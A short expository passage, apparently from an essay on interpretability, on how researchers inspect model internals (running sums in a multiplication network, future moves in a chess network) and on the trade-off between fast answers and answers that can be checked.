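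Researchers can sometimes look inside the student instead. They found running sums in the multiplication network and future moves in Leela's chess network, but they knew which intermediate results to look for. That is much harder to know when a model gives advice about an unfamiliar problem, so developers may have to choose between a faster answer and one that somebody can check. A golfer who remembers little of her last putt rarely has this problem, because everyone can see where the ball went.
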